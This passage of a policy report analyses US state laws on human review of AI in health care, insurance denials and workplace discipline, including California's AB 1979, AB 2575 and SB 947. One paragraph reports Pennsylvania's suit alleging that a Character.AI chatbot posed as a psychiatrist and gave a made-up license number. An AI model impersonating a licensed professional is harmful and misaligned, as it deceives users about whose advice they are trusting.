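| April 23 | Ensure that no clinical decision rests solely on the system's output, and that a professional exercises independent judgment when reviewing and approving a decision based on it |
| July 2 | Take reasonable steps to ensure that a professional retains the ability to exercise independent judgment, and do not let AI independently perform licensed functions |
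| Final, September 30 | Same two rules as July, with a revised definition of the systems covered |

The March version, described in the Assembly Committee on Health's *AB 1979 (Bonta)* (2026), would have prohibited much ordinary software, since reading a scan requires judgment even when AI only highlights a shadow on it. The April 9 version, summarized in the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026), focused on replacement. The Medical Board of California reports that this version still met significant opposition and that legislators responded with the April 23 wording.

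That wording banned sole reliance and required review. It also applied to more activities than the final law names. Its list of clinical decisions included assessing patients, teaching them about their care after discharge, and handing responsibility for a patient from one professional to another. The final law has no such list and excludes much patient education.

Amendments then softened the bill in stages, as the legislative digests in CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026) show. One amendment changed the wording from a professional who "exercises" judgment to one who "retains the ability to exercise" it. A later amendment dropped the ban on sole reliance and required only reasonable steps.

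In the discharge example, the April 23 version required the hospital to have a professional review the recommendation and think about it independently. The hospital would have been in breach if a nurse had approved the recommendation without looking at the patient. Under the final law, the hospital can answer that it trained the nurse, allowed enough time and never discouraged disagreement.

The hospital's position has some merit, because an employer can control a nurse's workload and instructions but can't guarantee what the nurse thinks about before approving an AI output. A coalition that included Kaiser Permanente, the records company Epic and America's Physician Groups told legislators that the April 23 version of the bill would require new audits and documentation to demonstrate "independent professional judgment". The California Chamber of Commerce objected that the bill left unclear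 which outputs counted as clinical decisions. Legislators removed the duty to review, though they could have met these objections with a more modest duty, such as requiring the hospital to give a professional the patient's record and time to read it.

The change only partly weakened the bill, because lawmakers added the ban on AI independently performing licensed functions after April. That ban comes close to what the nurses' union had asked for. The union rejected what it called the "false promise of a human-in-the-loop model", in which AI makes the real decision and a clinician signs off. It wanted a "human in command", meaning that the clinician actually makes the decision. The final law forbids AI from taking the clinician's place, but a clinician who habitually accepts its advice can still technically comply.

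In support of the bill, Bonta cited an experiment in which clinicians diagnosed patients less accurately with help from a biased AI model than on their own.

The amendments reduced opposition to the bill. The California Hospital Association urged a no vote in May unless legislators amended the bill (Farouk (2026), in *Vote NO on AB 1979*), but it later became neutral, according to the association's *Bill Tracker* (2026). The California Medical Association appears on the Medical Board's list of opponents of the April 23 version but not on its list for the July version. Kaiser Permanente and the Chamber of Commerce went from opposing the bill outright to opposing it unless amended. Consumer Watchdog and the California Labor Federation supported both versions. The Medical Board took a neutral position on the July version.

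### Weak enforcement against hospitals

AB 1979 places its duties on organizations but specifies few consequences for them. If a physician violates the law, the Medical Board or the Osteopathic Medical Board has jurisdiction. If a violation amounts to practicing a health profession without a license, the board for that profession can ask a court to stop it.

A hospital could therefore face an injunction for letting software do a nurse's job, but probably not for merely pressuring nurses to follow the software, because every nurse involved has a license. The Department of Public Health might still act, since the law leaves regulators' other powers intact, but AB 1979 does not specify a penalty the department could impose for this violation.

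The April 23 version treated violations as unfair competition, with civil penalties of up to $2,500 each. According to digests of earlier versions, the new duties on hospitals and clinics would also have expanded the scope of a crime. The final law contains no such civil penalty, and its digest mentions criminal liability only in connection with the chatbot rules. The Medical Board expects its enforcement costs to be minor unless it seeks an injunction, the strongest remedy the law provides. An injunction could involve major litigation costs, which may discourage the board from seeking one.

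### SB 903 and mental health care

SB 903, by State Senator Steve Padilla, would have required the review that AB 1979 leaves out, but only in mental health care. Nonalgorithmic's *Who sets the rules of engagement for AI agents?* (2026), an essay by Azra Bihorac, lists five things that AI could not have done without a licensed professional's review and approval:

- decide on a patient's therapy
- communicate with patients as part of therapy
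- assess or diagnose a patient, make recommendations or draw up a treatment plan
- identify a patient's emotions or mental state
- screen patients or sort them by urgency

The bill made two exceptions. AI could hold therapeutic conversations on its own if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorized it for that use and it complied with federal privacy law. It could also score a standard questionnaire and send the result to a professional, but it could not use the score to judge the person's condition or how urgently they needed help.

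Suppose a clinic sends a depression questionnaire to 500 new patients. Software could add up all the scores in seconds, but a professional would have had to decide what each meant, including the 300 or so that looked reassuring. TechNet, a technology industry group, said this would put "a clinician bottleneck" in front of screening tools when there were already too few behavioral health workers. But a patient who plays down suicidal thoughts on the form may get a reassuring score, and a professional who can see the patient's history might notice.

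Newsom agreed with the critics on this point. In his veto message, he objected to how broad the restrictions were, including the requirement for direct approval of routine screening decisions, according to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026). He invited legislators to keep working on ways to preserve professional judgment without all of the bill's requirements.

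AB 1979 still prohibits clinics from using AI to perform functions that require a therapist's license. But a company that sells a therapy chatbot directly to the public is not a clinic, and AB 1979 regulates only how that company handles medical information.

### AB 2575 and the right to override

AB 2575, by Assemblymember Liz Ortega, addressed what happens to a clinician who disagrees with the software, or who follows it and turns out to be wrong. The California Nurses Association sponsored it with the state's federation of labor unions. The Medical Board of California analyzed the April 23 version, which had three main parts: a notice to staff, protection from retaliation and a limit on one defense in lawsuits.

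For users of a clinical decision support system, the notice had to describe the system's purpose, the patients it suited, the data it used, how its developer had tested it and its known risks. It also had to state that workers providing direct patient care could override the system when their professional judgment, the standard of care or the law required it. Hospitals would have given the notice to new staff, and to existing staff at least 90 days before introducing a system or materially changing its function. Read literally, the 90-day requirement could have delayed the repair of a faulty tool.

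The University of California estimated that compliance would cost it about $30 million a year, mostly to get detailed information from vendors about every system, according to the California Assembly's *AB 2575 (Ortega)* (2026).

An employer could not retaliate against a worker "based solely on" the worker's decision to override the system or rely on it. A worker who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Commissioner.

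Legislators amended AB 2575 three times in August. On August 28, the Senate voted 18 to 10 in favor of the bill, three votes short of the 21 it needed to pass, and then agreed to reconsider it (LegiScan's *CA AB2575* (2026)). The bill later reached the governor, who vetoed it.

### The dispute over retaliation

Ortega argued that employers press health care workers to defer to AI systems that may be wrong, and that workers risk professional and legal blame when they follow bad advice. Suppose the nurse in the discharge example keeps the patient in the hospital, and the patient turns out to be fine. After this happens several times, a manager complains about wasted beds and gives the nurse a poor appraisal. The nurse could argue that the hospital failed to take the reasonable steps AB 1979 requires to preserve independent judgment. But AB 1979 gives the nurse no complaint procedure, so a regulator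 would have to take up the case. SB 947, which Newsom signed the same day, would not help if the manager decided on the appraisal without software.

Bihorac similarly argues that naming the clinician as the person who keeps judgment does not settle what happens when exercising that judgment means "resisting a system the institution has purchased".

Hospitals, health plans and physicians' groups replied that the safeguards already existed. Their coalition wrote in the California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026) that California's health professionals "retain full oversight and responsibility". Licensing law partly supports this argument. Physicians have to meet the standard of care whatever a program recommends, and those who don't can face malpractice claims.

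But those rules govern the clinician's conduct, not the employer's reaction to it. A nurse's license may require independent judgment, yet a manager could still punish the nurse for using it. AB 2575 was meant to address that conflict. The Assembly's analysis does not count workers punished for overriding AI, so it is uncertain how often this happens.

The coalition also objected that the bill would give workers "unrestrained authority to override" the software. A nurse might ignore a correct warning of infection, and the hospital could not respond through peer review or discipline without risking liability. This objection seems to conflict with the claim that clinicians already have full oversight. Both could be true if the coalition meant that clinicians make the decisions and hospitals supervise the clinicians, but then their supervision could also be a source of the pressure that Ortega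 described.

Overriding good AI advice can harm a patient as much as following bad advice. Members of a committee of the state board that licenses therapists had noted the same problem in April. They thought the protection might free workers from professional accountability and place all of it on the employer (California Board of Behavioral Sciences, 2026). Legislators then specified that the protection applied only to retaliation based "solely" on the override or reliance, and that workers still had to meet the standard of care. The hospital association later described AB 2575 as barring adverse action "even when a patient is harmed", which goes further than that wording.

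Even with the amendment, a dispute would be hard to resolve if a hospital fired a nurse who had overridden a correct warning. The hospital would say it was punishing poor care, and the nurse would say it was punishing the override. Resolving the complaint would require deciding whether the override met the standard of care, but the bill sent such complaints to the Labor Commissioner, whose staff mostly handle employment disputes.

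According to Bihorac, Newsom vetoed the bill because it would have required the Labor Commissioner to decide questions about clinical standards beyond the office's expertise. The objection is about who should judge these cases, not whether workers need protection. A future bill could have a licensing board decide the clinical question and leave the rest to the Labor Commissioner.

The unions won on seven of the nine AI bills they pushed that year but had hoped for more on health care, according to *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026). Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California Labor Federation, said they still had work to do to "demand human oversight of these technologies".

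### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) applies this idea to automated systems. When one fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame despite having had little control over it, which protects the technology and the organization behind it. One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Its autopilot switched off when ice blocked the speed sensors, and pilots accustomed to automated flight had only a few minutes to work out what was wrong. Much of the public discussion afterwards blamed the pilots.

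A doctor who has to check an AI system's advice may be in a similar position. The doctor often didn't choose the system, can't see how it reached its conclusion and has many other patients. Yet in most states the health care provider is the liable party when an AI tool contributes to harm, according to Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI (Tanner, 2026, *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*).

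AB 2575 would have barred anyone who developed, modified, selected or deployed an AI system from arguing that a doctor's failure to override it was a "superseding cause" of a patient's injury. A superseding cause is a later event that breaks the chain between a defendant's mistake and the injury. Suppose a tool wrongly rates an infected patient as low risk, the doctor follows it, and the patient loses a leg and sues the developer, the hospital and the doctor. Without the bill, the developer could argue that the doctor's failure to override the tool was a superseding cause. If the court agreed, the developer would owe the patient nothing, however badly it had built the tool. The bill would have denied this defense to the hospital as well.

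Doctors could still be found at fault under the bill, and defendants could still present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the relative fault of others. If a jury found the developer 50% at fault, the hospital 20% and the doctor 30%, the developer could not avoid its share by blaming the doctor. This seems a sensible way to apply Elish's idea, which does not fit every mistake. A doctor with forty cases waiting and no access to the tool's reasoning had little control, but one who stood at the bedside and ignored an obvious infection had a good deal and fairly bears some blame.

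However, AB 2575 would have removed only the most extreme form of the problem. A developer could still have argued to the jury that the doctor was 90% at fault. The clause also would not have affected discipline by a licensing board. The bill's notice requirement might have made the doctor look more responsible, because the hospital could have proved that it had explained the tool's weaknesses and the right to override.

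The clause may also have changed less than either side expected. Courts generally ask whether a later failure was foreseeable before they let it break the chain of causation, and developers can easily foresee that busy clinicians will sometimes accept wrong advice.

According to Bihorac, Newsom's veto message did not discuss the liability clause, so his view of it is unknown. Without that clause, AB 1979 could make a clinician's legal position slightly worse, because a hospital that keeps good records of its reasonable steps will have evidence that the doctor was free to disagree with the AI. The hospital can use that evidence in its own defense when the doctor did not disagree.

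Physicians' groups have taken different positions on this. The California Medical Association joined the coalition against AB 2575. The coalition also objected to the bill's notices and its rules on retaliation. The American Medical Association (AMA) argues that responsibility should fall on whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and prevent harm. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the AMA published a framework in October 2026 that divides liability among physicians, developers and health systems. According to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026), the AMA's position is that each should answer for its own part.

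The AMA's framework also targets indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts. Under such a clause, a hospital might agree to cover the developer's losses if a patient sues. A ban on the superseding-cause defense would not stop a developer that lost in court from recovering its losses from the hospital.

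## Health laws in Texas, Arizona, Illinois and other states, and federal limits on them

Texas, Arizona and Illinois passed human-review requirements for AI in health care in 2025. The Texas law covers practitioners who use AI to diagnose patients, the Arizona law covers health insurers, and the Illinois law covers therapists. Illinois restricted AI in therapy in August 2025, more than a year before California's governor vetoed a similar bill, SB 903. None of the three laws expressly requires anyone to read the patient's full medical record.

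### Texas: the records that AI creates

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188* took effect on September 1, 2025. It lets a health care practitioner use AI for diagnostic purposes, which include recommending a diagnosis or treatment based on the patient's medical record. The practitioner must act within the scope of their license, obey any other law on AI, and review "all records created with artificial intelligence" in line with the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records.

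Practitioners must tell patients that they use AI in this way, even if they have reviewed everything it produced. California's AB 3030, by contrast, lets clinics omit the disclaimer from an AI-written message that a professional has reviewed.

The statute requires the doctor to review what the software wrote, but not the records it drew on. For example, a doctor might ask an AI program why a patient is always tired, and the program might search ten years of records and write a two-page note that suggests a thyroid problem. If the program overlooked a low blood count from the fourth year, the doctor could review the note as required and still not learn of it. The Medical Board's standards could require a more thorough review. It is also unclear whether a suggestion that appears on a screen and is never saved counts as a "record."

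Legislators changed the purpose of the review before passing the bill. An earlier version required practitioners to review AI-created records "to ensure that the data is accurate and properly managed", according to a Texas Legislature summary. A House amendment replaced those words with the reference to the board's standards. An obvious error left in the record would have been strong evidence of a poor review under the earlier wording, but under the final wording a doctor can answer that the review followed professional standards even though it missed the error.

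The state attorney general can seek up to $5,000 for a negligent violation and $25,000 for a knowing or intentional one. The law's highest penalty, $250,000, applies only to the knowing or intentional use of protected health information for financial gain, so it would rarely apply to a skipped review. Licensing agencies can suspend or revoke a license only after three or more violations.

### Arizona: the insurer's refusals

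Arizona's *House Bill 2175* (2025) requires a health insurer's medical director to "individually review the denial" before the insurer denies a claim or prior authorization request on grounds of medical necessity. The director must use "independent medical judgment" and can't base the decision only on a recommendation, whatever its source. These duties took effect on July 1, 2026.

Arizona's law does not mention AI. An earlier version of the bill provided that AI "may not be used to deny" a claim or a prior authorization for any reason involving medical judgment, including a treatment's experimental status. The final law covers only medical necessity, so it protects patients less in that respect. But it stops the director from simply deferring to a nurse, an outside contractor or a paper checklist. It also avoids arguments about what counts as AI, such as Cigna's claim that its PxDx system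 is not an algorithm.

The word "individually" seems well suited to addressing the practice that former Cigna doctors described, in which a doctor could sign fifty refusals in ten seconds. A director in Arizona who did that would find it hard to argue that they had reviewed each refusal individually.

However, the director must review "the denial", which suggests that someone or something has already prepared a refusal before the director sees the case. Because of automation bias, that is a poor starting point for independent judgment. California's SB 1120 lists the patient's clinical history among the things the reviewer must consider, but Arizona's law has no such list. Arguably, nobody can exercise independent medical judgment without the patient's record, but an insurer might reply, as Cigna has, that the claim and the coverage policy were enough.

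The act contains no penalty of its own, so enforcement presumably depends on the insurance regulator's general powers. Another Arizona law, in effect since September 2025, removed the requirement that the medical director physically sign a written denial of prior authorization. Insurers must still keep internal records that identify the responsible director, according to ResourcePro's *Arizona Clarifies 2025 Health Insurance Denial Rules*.

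### Illinois: the therapist's treatment plan

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* lets licensed therapists use AI for administrative work, such as scheduling, and for supplementary work, such as preparing therapy notes, but they remain fully responsible for the output. If AI helps with notes from a recorded or transcribed session, the client must first receive written notice and give consent. Accepting an app's general terms of use does not count as consent.

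Therapists may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate with clients as part of therapy, or detect emotions or mental states. AI may generate recommendations and treatment plans, but only if the therapist reviews and approves them.

The Illinois act is stricter than California's SB 903 would have been. It bans the use of AI to detect emotions even if a therapist checks the result, and it has no exception for therapy software authorized by the FDA.

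The act also requires a therapist to approve a treatment plan, not just read it, so a therapist who has doubts can't meet the requirement by reading the plan and allowing its use. The act doesn't require therapists to compare the plan with the session notes, but they usually know their clients and can check the plan against that knowledge. An insurer's medical director has never met the patient and depends on the file.

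The act's definition of a licensed professional leaves out physicians, so the review duty does not appear to bind psychiatrists. Companies may not offer therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. The act exempts self-help materials that are not presented as therapy, and the maker of an app marketed as a wellness coach might try to use that exemption.

Other states have copied parts of this approach. Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2026) reports that Colorado and Maine enacted similar limits on therapists in 2026, including the requirement to review treatment plans. Vermont lets mental health professionals use AI if they review and approve the services.

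The main differences between the three 2025 laws are as follows:

| Law | Trigger | Reviewer | What the reviewer must read | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas SB 1188 | Use of AI for diagnosis or treatment recommendations | The practitioner who uses it | All records created with AI | Up to $5,000 if negligent and $25,000 if knowing; license discipline after three violations |
| Arizona HB 2175 | An insurer's denial on grounds of medical necessity | The insurer's medical director | The denial | None in the act itself |
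| Illinois HB 1806 | An AI-generated therapeutic recommendation or treatment plan | The licensed therapist | The recommendation or plan | Up to $10,000 per violation, after a hearing |

### Which words an inspector can check

A duty is checkable if an outsider can say what evidence would prove a breach. The duty to "individually review" is at least partly checkable. If an insurer's system recorded fifty refusals in the same second, the director did not review them individually. But a director could open each refusal separately, look at it for two seconds and still comply on paper.

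Whether someone used "independent medical judgment" is much harder to check. As with SB 1120, a high rate of agreement with the software would prove little, so an inspector would have to examine a sample of files, preferably including some where the software was wrong.

A ban on relying solely on AI is weaker still, since almost any human contribution could satisfy it. Nebraska bars insurers' reviewers from basing certain coverage decisions solely on an "artificial intelligence-based algorithm", according to Mondaq.

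Oklahoma legislators considered House Bill 3675 in 2026. Mondaq's *State legislatures consider oversight of artificial intelligence in health insurance decisions* points out that the bill would require qualified professionals to review every determination, but would not require them to use independent judgment or stop them from relying on the AI's output. An inspector could easily count the reviews, but a reviewer who always agreed with the software would still comply.

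A human review requirement is easiest to check when it names an action that leaves a record. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1411*, a 2025 bill, proposed requiring a specialist to "open and document" the review of a patient's clinical records before an insurer that had used an algorithm for the initial review could refuse care. Medical records software commonly logs when someone opens a file, so an inspector could check whether the specialist had opened the records without asking what the specialist was thinking.

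Manatt Health reports that Texas requires behavior analysts, who often work with autistic children, to personally review all AI-generated treatment materials, verify that the information is accurate and evidence-based, and document the verification in the client's file. If the AI suggests a restrictive or punishment-based procedure, the analyst must also consider less intrusive alternatives and record the reasons for the choice. Reasons specific to one client are harder to fake than a statement of verification, which an analyst could paste into every file.

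Texas lets its insurance commissioner audit an insurer's use of automated decision systems at any time, according to *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), a brief by the health policy research group KFF. An audit of the software can show how it scores a request, but the commissioner would also need records of the human review to learn what the reviewer did next.

Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, has doubts about the effect of these laws. He told KFF Health News that most of the state legislation he had seen would require a human to sign off on decisions that AI proposed. Many insurers had already pledged in 2025 to have medical professionals review prior authorization denials involving clinical issues, so a law that requires only a signature may change little.

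### Utah's temporary human review

Utah is testing a system in which physicians review fewer of an AI's decisions over time. In January 2026, the state agreed to relax some of its rules for Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions. For the first 250 patients, a licensed physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, physicians review the decisions afterwards. After that, they check a monthly sample of 5% to 10%.

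In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The board objected that nobody had consulted it and that licensed practitioners should oversee refills. State officials refused, partly because physicians were still checking every renewal, but promised to consult the board on similar agreements in the future.

Unlike the Texas, Arizona and Illinois laws, the pilot should produce evidence of how often the AI is wrong. But 250 patients are too few to reliably detect rare mistakes. If the AI made a dangerous error once in 1,000 renewals, there would be a 78% chance of seeing none in the first 250, even if the physicians caught every error.

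### How many states regulate insurers' AI

The number of states with laws on AI in coverage decisions varies by tracker. KFF counted nine as of April 2026, according to Digital Health Insights. RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026), from around August, lists seven states that passed laws in 2026 (Alabama, Colorado, Georgia, Illinois, Iowa, Utah and Washington) and six with earlier laws (California, Texas, Arizona, Nebraska, Connecticut and Maryland). Adding Minnesota, which Manatt Health includes, brings the total to 14.

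That total covers laws on AI in coverage decisions generally, and fewer may require human review. According to Manatt Health, the 2026 laws in Alabama, Colorado, Georgia and Minnesota bar insurers from refusing care solely through AI without human review, while Utah's requires disclosure of AI use. The total could also be too low, because a tracker of AI laws may omit a state that has long required a clinician to make any decision to refuse care.

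Alabama's new law took effect on October 1, 2026. Those in Colorado, Georgia and Utah will take effect on January 1, 2027, and the new Illinois law on January 1, 2028.

Much of the content of these laws overlaps with California's. KFF cites Maryland's law for its limits on the use of patient data and Washington's for requiring that AI tools be applied "fairly and equitably", and California's SB 1120 contains both rules. The new Illinois law will go further by requiring a physician-led review before an insurer can downcode a claim, which means changing it to a cheaper billing code and paying the doctor less. Indiana has a similar rule and also requires a person to review claims that health care providers prepare with AI.

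Insurance regulators have acted more widely than legislatures. By April 2026, at least 25 regulators had issued guidance based on a model bulletin from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners. Under the bulletin, insurers should control the risks of their AI systems and comply with existing law. In a survey by the same association, 84% of 93 insurers said they used AI or machine learning.

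### The executive order against state AI laws

President Trump signed an executive order on December 11, 2025, that calls for a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI and directs federal agencies to act against state laws that conflict with it. An executive order gives instructions to the federal government and does not itself repeal a state law. The text in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) therefore relies on indirect methods:

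- The attorney general must set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Secretary of Commerce must publish a list of "onerous" state laws, and the states concerned lose access to some federal broadband money.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must explain when federal law on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs".
- White House advisers must draft a law for Congress that would override conflicting state laws.

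The order exempts some subjects from the proposed law, including child safety and states' own use of AI. It does not exempt health insurance or professional licensing, although it allows for further exemptions. The exemptions apply only to the proposal to Congress, not to the task force's lawsuits.

The order's main objections do not apply very well to human-review requirements, because a rule that a doctor must check an AI recommendation does not make a model alter a truthful output. Disclosure duties, such as those in Texas and Utah, may be more open to challenge, because the order also directs the Commerce Department to look for laws that force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment.

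The order had produced little by summer 2026. The Commerce Department's list was due on March 11, but Manatt Health reported in its summer review that the department still had not published it. The task force had acted only against Colorado's general AI law. In July, the FTC sought comments on a proposed statement that federal law overrides laws like Colorado's where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no power to override state law (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

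The administration also pressured Republican allies in states such as Florida and Utah, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026). Utah still enacted its disclosure law for insurers that year.

### Bills in Congress

As of late November 2026, Congress had passed no law overriding state AI laws in general. Republicans tried in 2025 to include a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in a budget law, but failed. In March 2026, the White House published recommendations that would override "cumbersome" state AI laws but keep general laws that protect consumers and prevent fraud. KFF found nothing in the recommendations specific to health care or insurance claims.

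A state could describe a human-review requirement for insurers as consumer protection, though an insurer might call it an AI law. Arizona would find it easier to argue that its requirement is consumer protection, because its statute does not mention AI. KFF considers it an open question whether the federal government can override state consumer protections in this area.

The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower. It would bar states from imposing certain new duties on AI developers. The duties concern transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in July. A draft they released in June would have suspended state laws on the development of AI models for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported.

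The FRONTIER Act would not override the health laws. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says that the Act preserves generally applicable laws and state rules for those who deploy or use AI, a group that includes insurers, doctors and therapists. An insurer that built its own review software might call itself a developer, but a rule about who may refuse an MRI scan does not concern catastrophic risk. In November, Trahan proposed going further by letting states keep any law more protective than the federal one. Her party, the Democrats, takes control of the House in January 2027.

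Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, has drafted a broader bill to override state AI laws. MultiState expects it to face significant political hurdles.

### Patients outside the states' reach

ERISA, an older federal law, limits the state health laws more than the executive order does. Under ERISA, state insurance rules generally don't apply to self-funded employer plans, which, according to KFF, cover most workers with employer insurance.

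Those workers have some federal protection. ERISA requires a "full and fair" review of claims, although no federal guidance explains what that means when an insurer uses AI. The US Department of Labor sued a large claims administrator for allegedly denying claims automatically and in bulk, without evaluating medical necessity in each case. The case ended in a settlement that created a fund for the patients. The central issue in the department's complaint, as in Arizona's law, was whether anyone had looked at each claim individually.

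State insurance laws also do not govern traditional Medicare, where the federal government has been testing AI. Since January 2026, a pilot program called WISeR has used technology companies to review requests for certain services in six states, including Arizona and Texas. A Phoenix resident with ordinary private insurance is entitled to an individual review by the insurer's medical director, but after moving to traditional Medicare at 65, that person may have a request reviewed under WISeR's rules instead.

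The Government Accountability Office concluded in May that the administration should have submitted WISeR to Congress before starting it. In June, a House committee voted to cut off the program's funding for 2027, but neither chamber had passed the spending bill by the time of Manatt Health's review.

### Enforcement so far

Manatt Health's review describes no penalties or court challenges under the Texas, Arizona or Illinois laws. That is weak evidence that there have been none, because a policy review could easily miss a disciplinary case against one therapist, and Arizona's law was only weeks old at the time.

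In May 2026, Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI, under a much older rule against practicing medicine without a license. One of the company's chatbots had allegedly presented itself as a psychiatrist and given a made-up Pennsylvania license number. The state relies on its Medical Practice Act, which lets it seek a court order without first proving that a patient was harmed. By summer, no court had decided whether the company broke the law. Illinois could bring a similar case about therapy more easily, because its act expressly applies to companies that offer therapy through AI.

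## Discipline and dismissal: California's No Robo Bosses Act

SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act of 2026, prohibits California employers from relying solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss workers. An employer that relies primarily on such a system must have a person corroborate the decision. Governor Newsom signed the act on September 30, 2026, almost a year after he vetoed a broader bill, SB 7. The requirements take effect on July 1, 2027.

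### Automated dismissals in practice

The best-documented case comes from an Amazon warehouse in Baltimore. In 2018, a lawyer for Amazon wrote to the National Labor Relations Board about a worker the company had fired. According to SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026), the lawyer explained that Amazon's system tracked each worker's rate and automatically generated warnings and terminations "without input from supervisors". The Verge, which published the letter in April 2019, reported that the warehouse, which employed about 2,500 people full time, had dismissed about 300 full-time workers for low productivity in just over a year.

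Amazon denied that an automatic system fired anyone and said that supervisors could override it. The letter and the denial could both be true if supervisors could step in but seldom did. Checking this would require the number of dismissals that supervisors stopped, which does not appear to be public.

Broader evidence is thin. Supporters of SB 947 cited a 2025 survey by the careers website ResumeBuilder, in which 60% of managers used AI for important decisions about workers, including raises, layoffs and dismissals. A fifth of those managers, or 12% of the total, let AI make final decisions without human input. Because the survey combines dismissals with raises, it can't show how many people have lost their jobs this way. BenefitsPRO (2025) reported that State Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote both bills, counted more than 550 "bossware" products for monitoring and managing workers. He warned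 that some had led to mistaken firings, but the number of products doesn't show how often that happens.

One company's AI cameras penalized delivery drivers when other cars cut them off, and the drivers missed out on bonuses. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted this case, from a 2022 White House document, in its June 2026 analysis of SB 947. A manager would presumably have seen the other car by watching the video, but not by reading only the driver's score.

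### Employers and systems covered

The act applies to private employers of any size, labor contractors and public bodies such as cities, school districts and the California State University. The University of California has to comply only if its governing board agrees.

SB 947 protects only employees. Earlier versions also protected independent contractors and covered "deactivation", which usually means shutting a gig worker out of an app. Legislators removed both late in the process, as the bill digests on CalMatters show. Uber and Lyft had opposed the June version. SB 947 therefore does not stop an app company from letting software alone cut off a driver who is genuinely an independent contractor.

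The definition of an automated decision system covers many everyday products. The Assembly committee's examples include WorkTime, which monitors office workers' computers and scores how productive and distracted the workers are, and Centrical, which ranks workers using data on completed tasks, accuracy and sales. A database of timesheets falls outside the definition, but a program that turns the timesheets into a score for managers probably falls within it.

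SB 947 does not define "disciplinary decision". A suspension would surely count, but a lost bonus or a worse shift might not, even if software imposed it for a supposed mistake.

### What corroboration requires

An employer that relies primarily on the software's output must "direct a human to corroborate the decision". The reviewer may use a supervisor's evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews or interviews with witnesses. But under the enacted text, which GovBuddy reproduces, the reviewer may instead use the data that the system itself collected or used.

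This alternative weakens the duty a good deal. Suppose a faulty handheld scanner misses a fifth of the items a warehouse worker collects. The scan log will confirm the worker's low score because both come from the same scanner. SmarterArticles compares this to checking a machine's homework with the machine's own numbers. That comparison is fair when the data are wrong, but if the software produced a wrong result from accurate data, as with the delivery cameras, the system's own data may be enough to show the mistake.

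The act is firmer about failed checks. If the employer can't corroborate the output, or the reviewer finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it to discipline or dismiss the employee. The employer can still act on other evidence.

SB 947 allows any person to be the reviewer, including the supervisor who wants to dismiss the employee. Unlike Colorado's law, it does not require the reviewer to have training or the authority to override the system. It also sets no minimum time for the review and does not expressly require a record of it.

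### A slow worker in a warehouse

Suppose a warehouse expects workers to collect 100 items an hour. Its software calculates that one worker averaged 82 over four weeks and recommends dismissing her. She collected 100 an hour in two of those weeks and 64 in the other two, when the conveyor belt near her station was broken.

What her manager must do depends on how heavily the employer relies on the recommendation:

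| Reliance on the software | Example | Duties under SB 947 |
|---|---|---|
| Sole | The system sends the dismissal and nobody considers anything else | The employer may not dismiss her on this basis |
| Primary | The manager treats the recommendation as the main reason | A human must corroborate it, and the employer must give her a written notice and describe her data if she asks |
| Minor | The manager decides mainly on other evidence, such as repeated safety violations | No duty to corroborate or give notice, but the employer may have to prove that its reliance was minor |

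If a manager sees only the recommendation and clicks "approve", it is unclear whether the employer has relied on it solely or primarily. The employer could argue that the manager made the decision, and employers may favor that reading. The employment law firm CDF Labor Law titled its summary of the bill *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026). Judge Drozd rejected a similar argument in the Cigna case, but his ruling concerned insurance and does not bind anyone who interprets SB 947.

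If the employer relies primarily on the system's output, the result may depend on what the reviewer thinks needs corroborating. One clause refers to corroborating "the decision", while the next clause and the rules on notices refer to the output. A reviewer who recalculates the average will get 82 and may stop there, which confirms the number but doesn't show that the worker deserves to lose her job. A reviewer who looks at each week separately will notice the sudden drop and might ask the shift supervisor about it. After learning about the conveyor belt, the reviewer should find the output misleading, and the employer could no longer use it to dismiss her.

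The manager must also check the quota itself, however much the employer relies on the software. California law already requires employers to disclose quotas in writing. An employer may not punish a worker for missing a quota that was undisclosed or that leaves no time for meal and rest breaks, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 7* (2025).

#### How an employer might call its reliance minor

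The act does not define "primarily", so the employer has room to argue. It might point to a poor evaluation from the worker's supervisor and two earlier warnings, and the manager might testify that these would have led to dismissal anyway. Records of managers rejecting similar recommendations would help too.

This evidence is weaker if the supervisor copied the figure of 82 into the evaluation and the software triggered both warnings, because all three documents would then come from the same source. The act does not address this problem, and it lists supervisors' evaluations as acceptable corroboration regardless of where the supervisor got the information.

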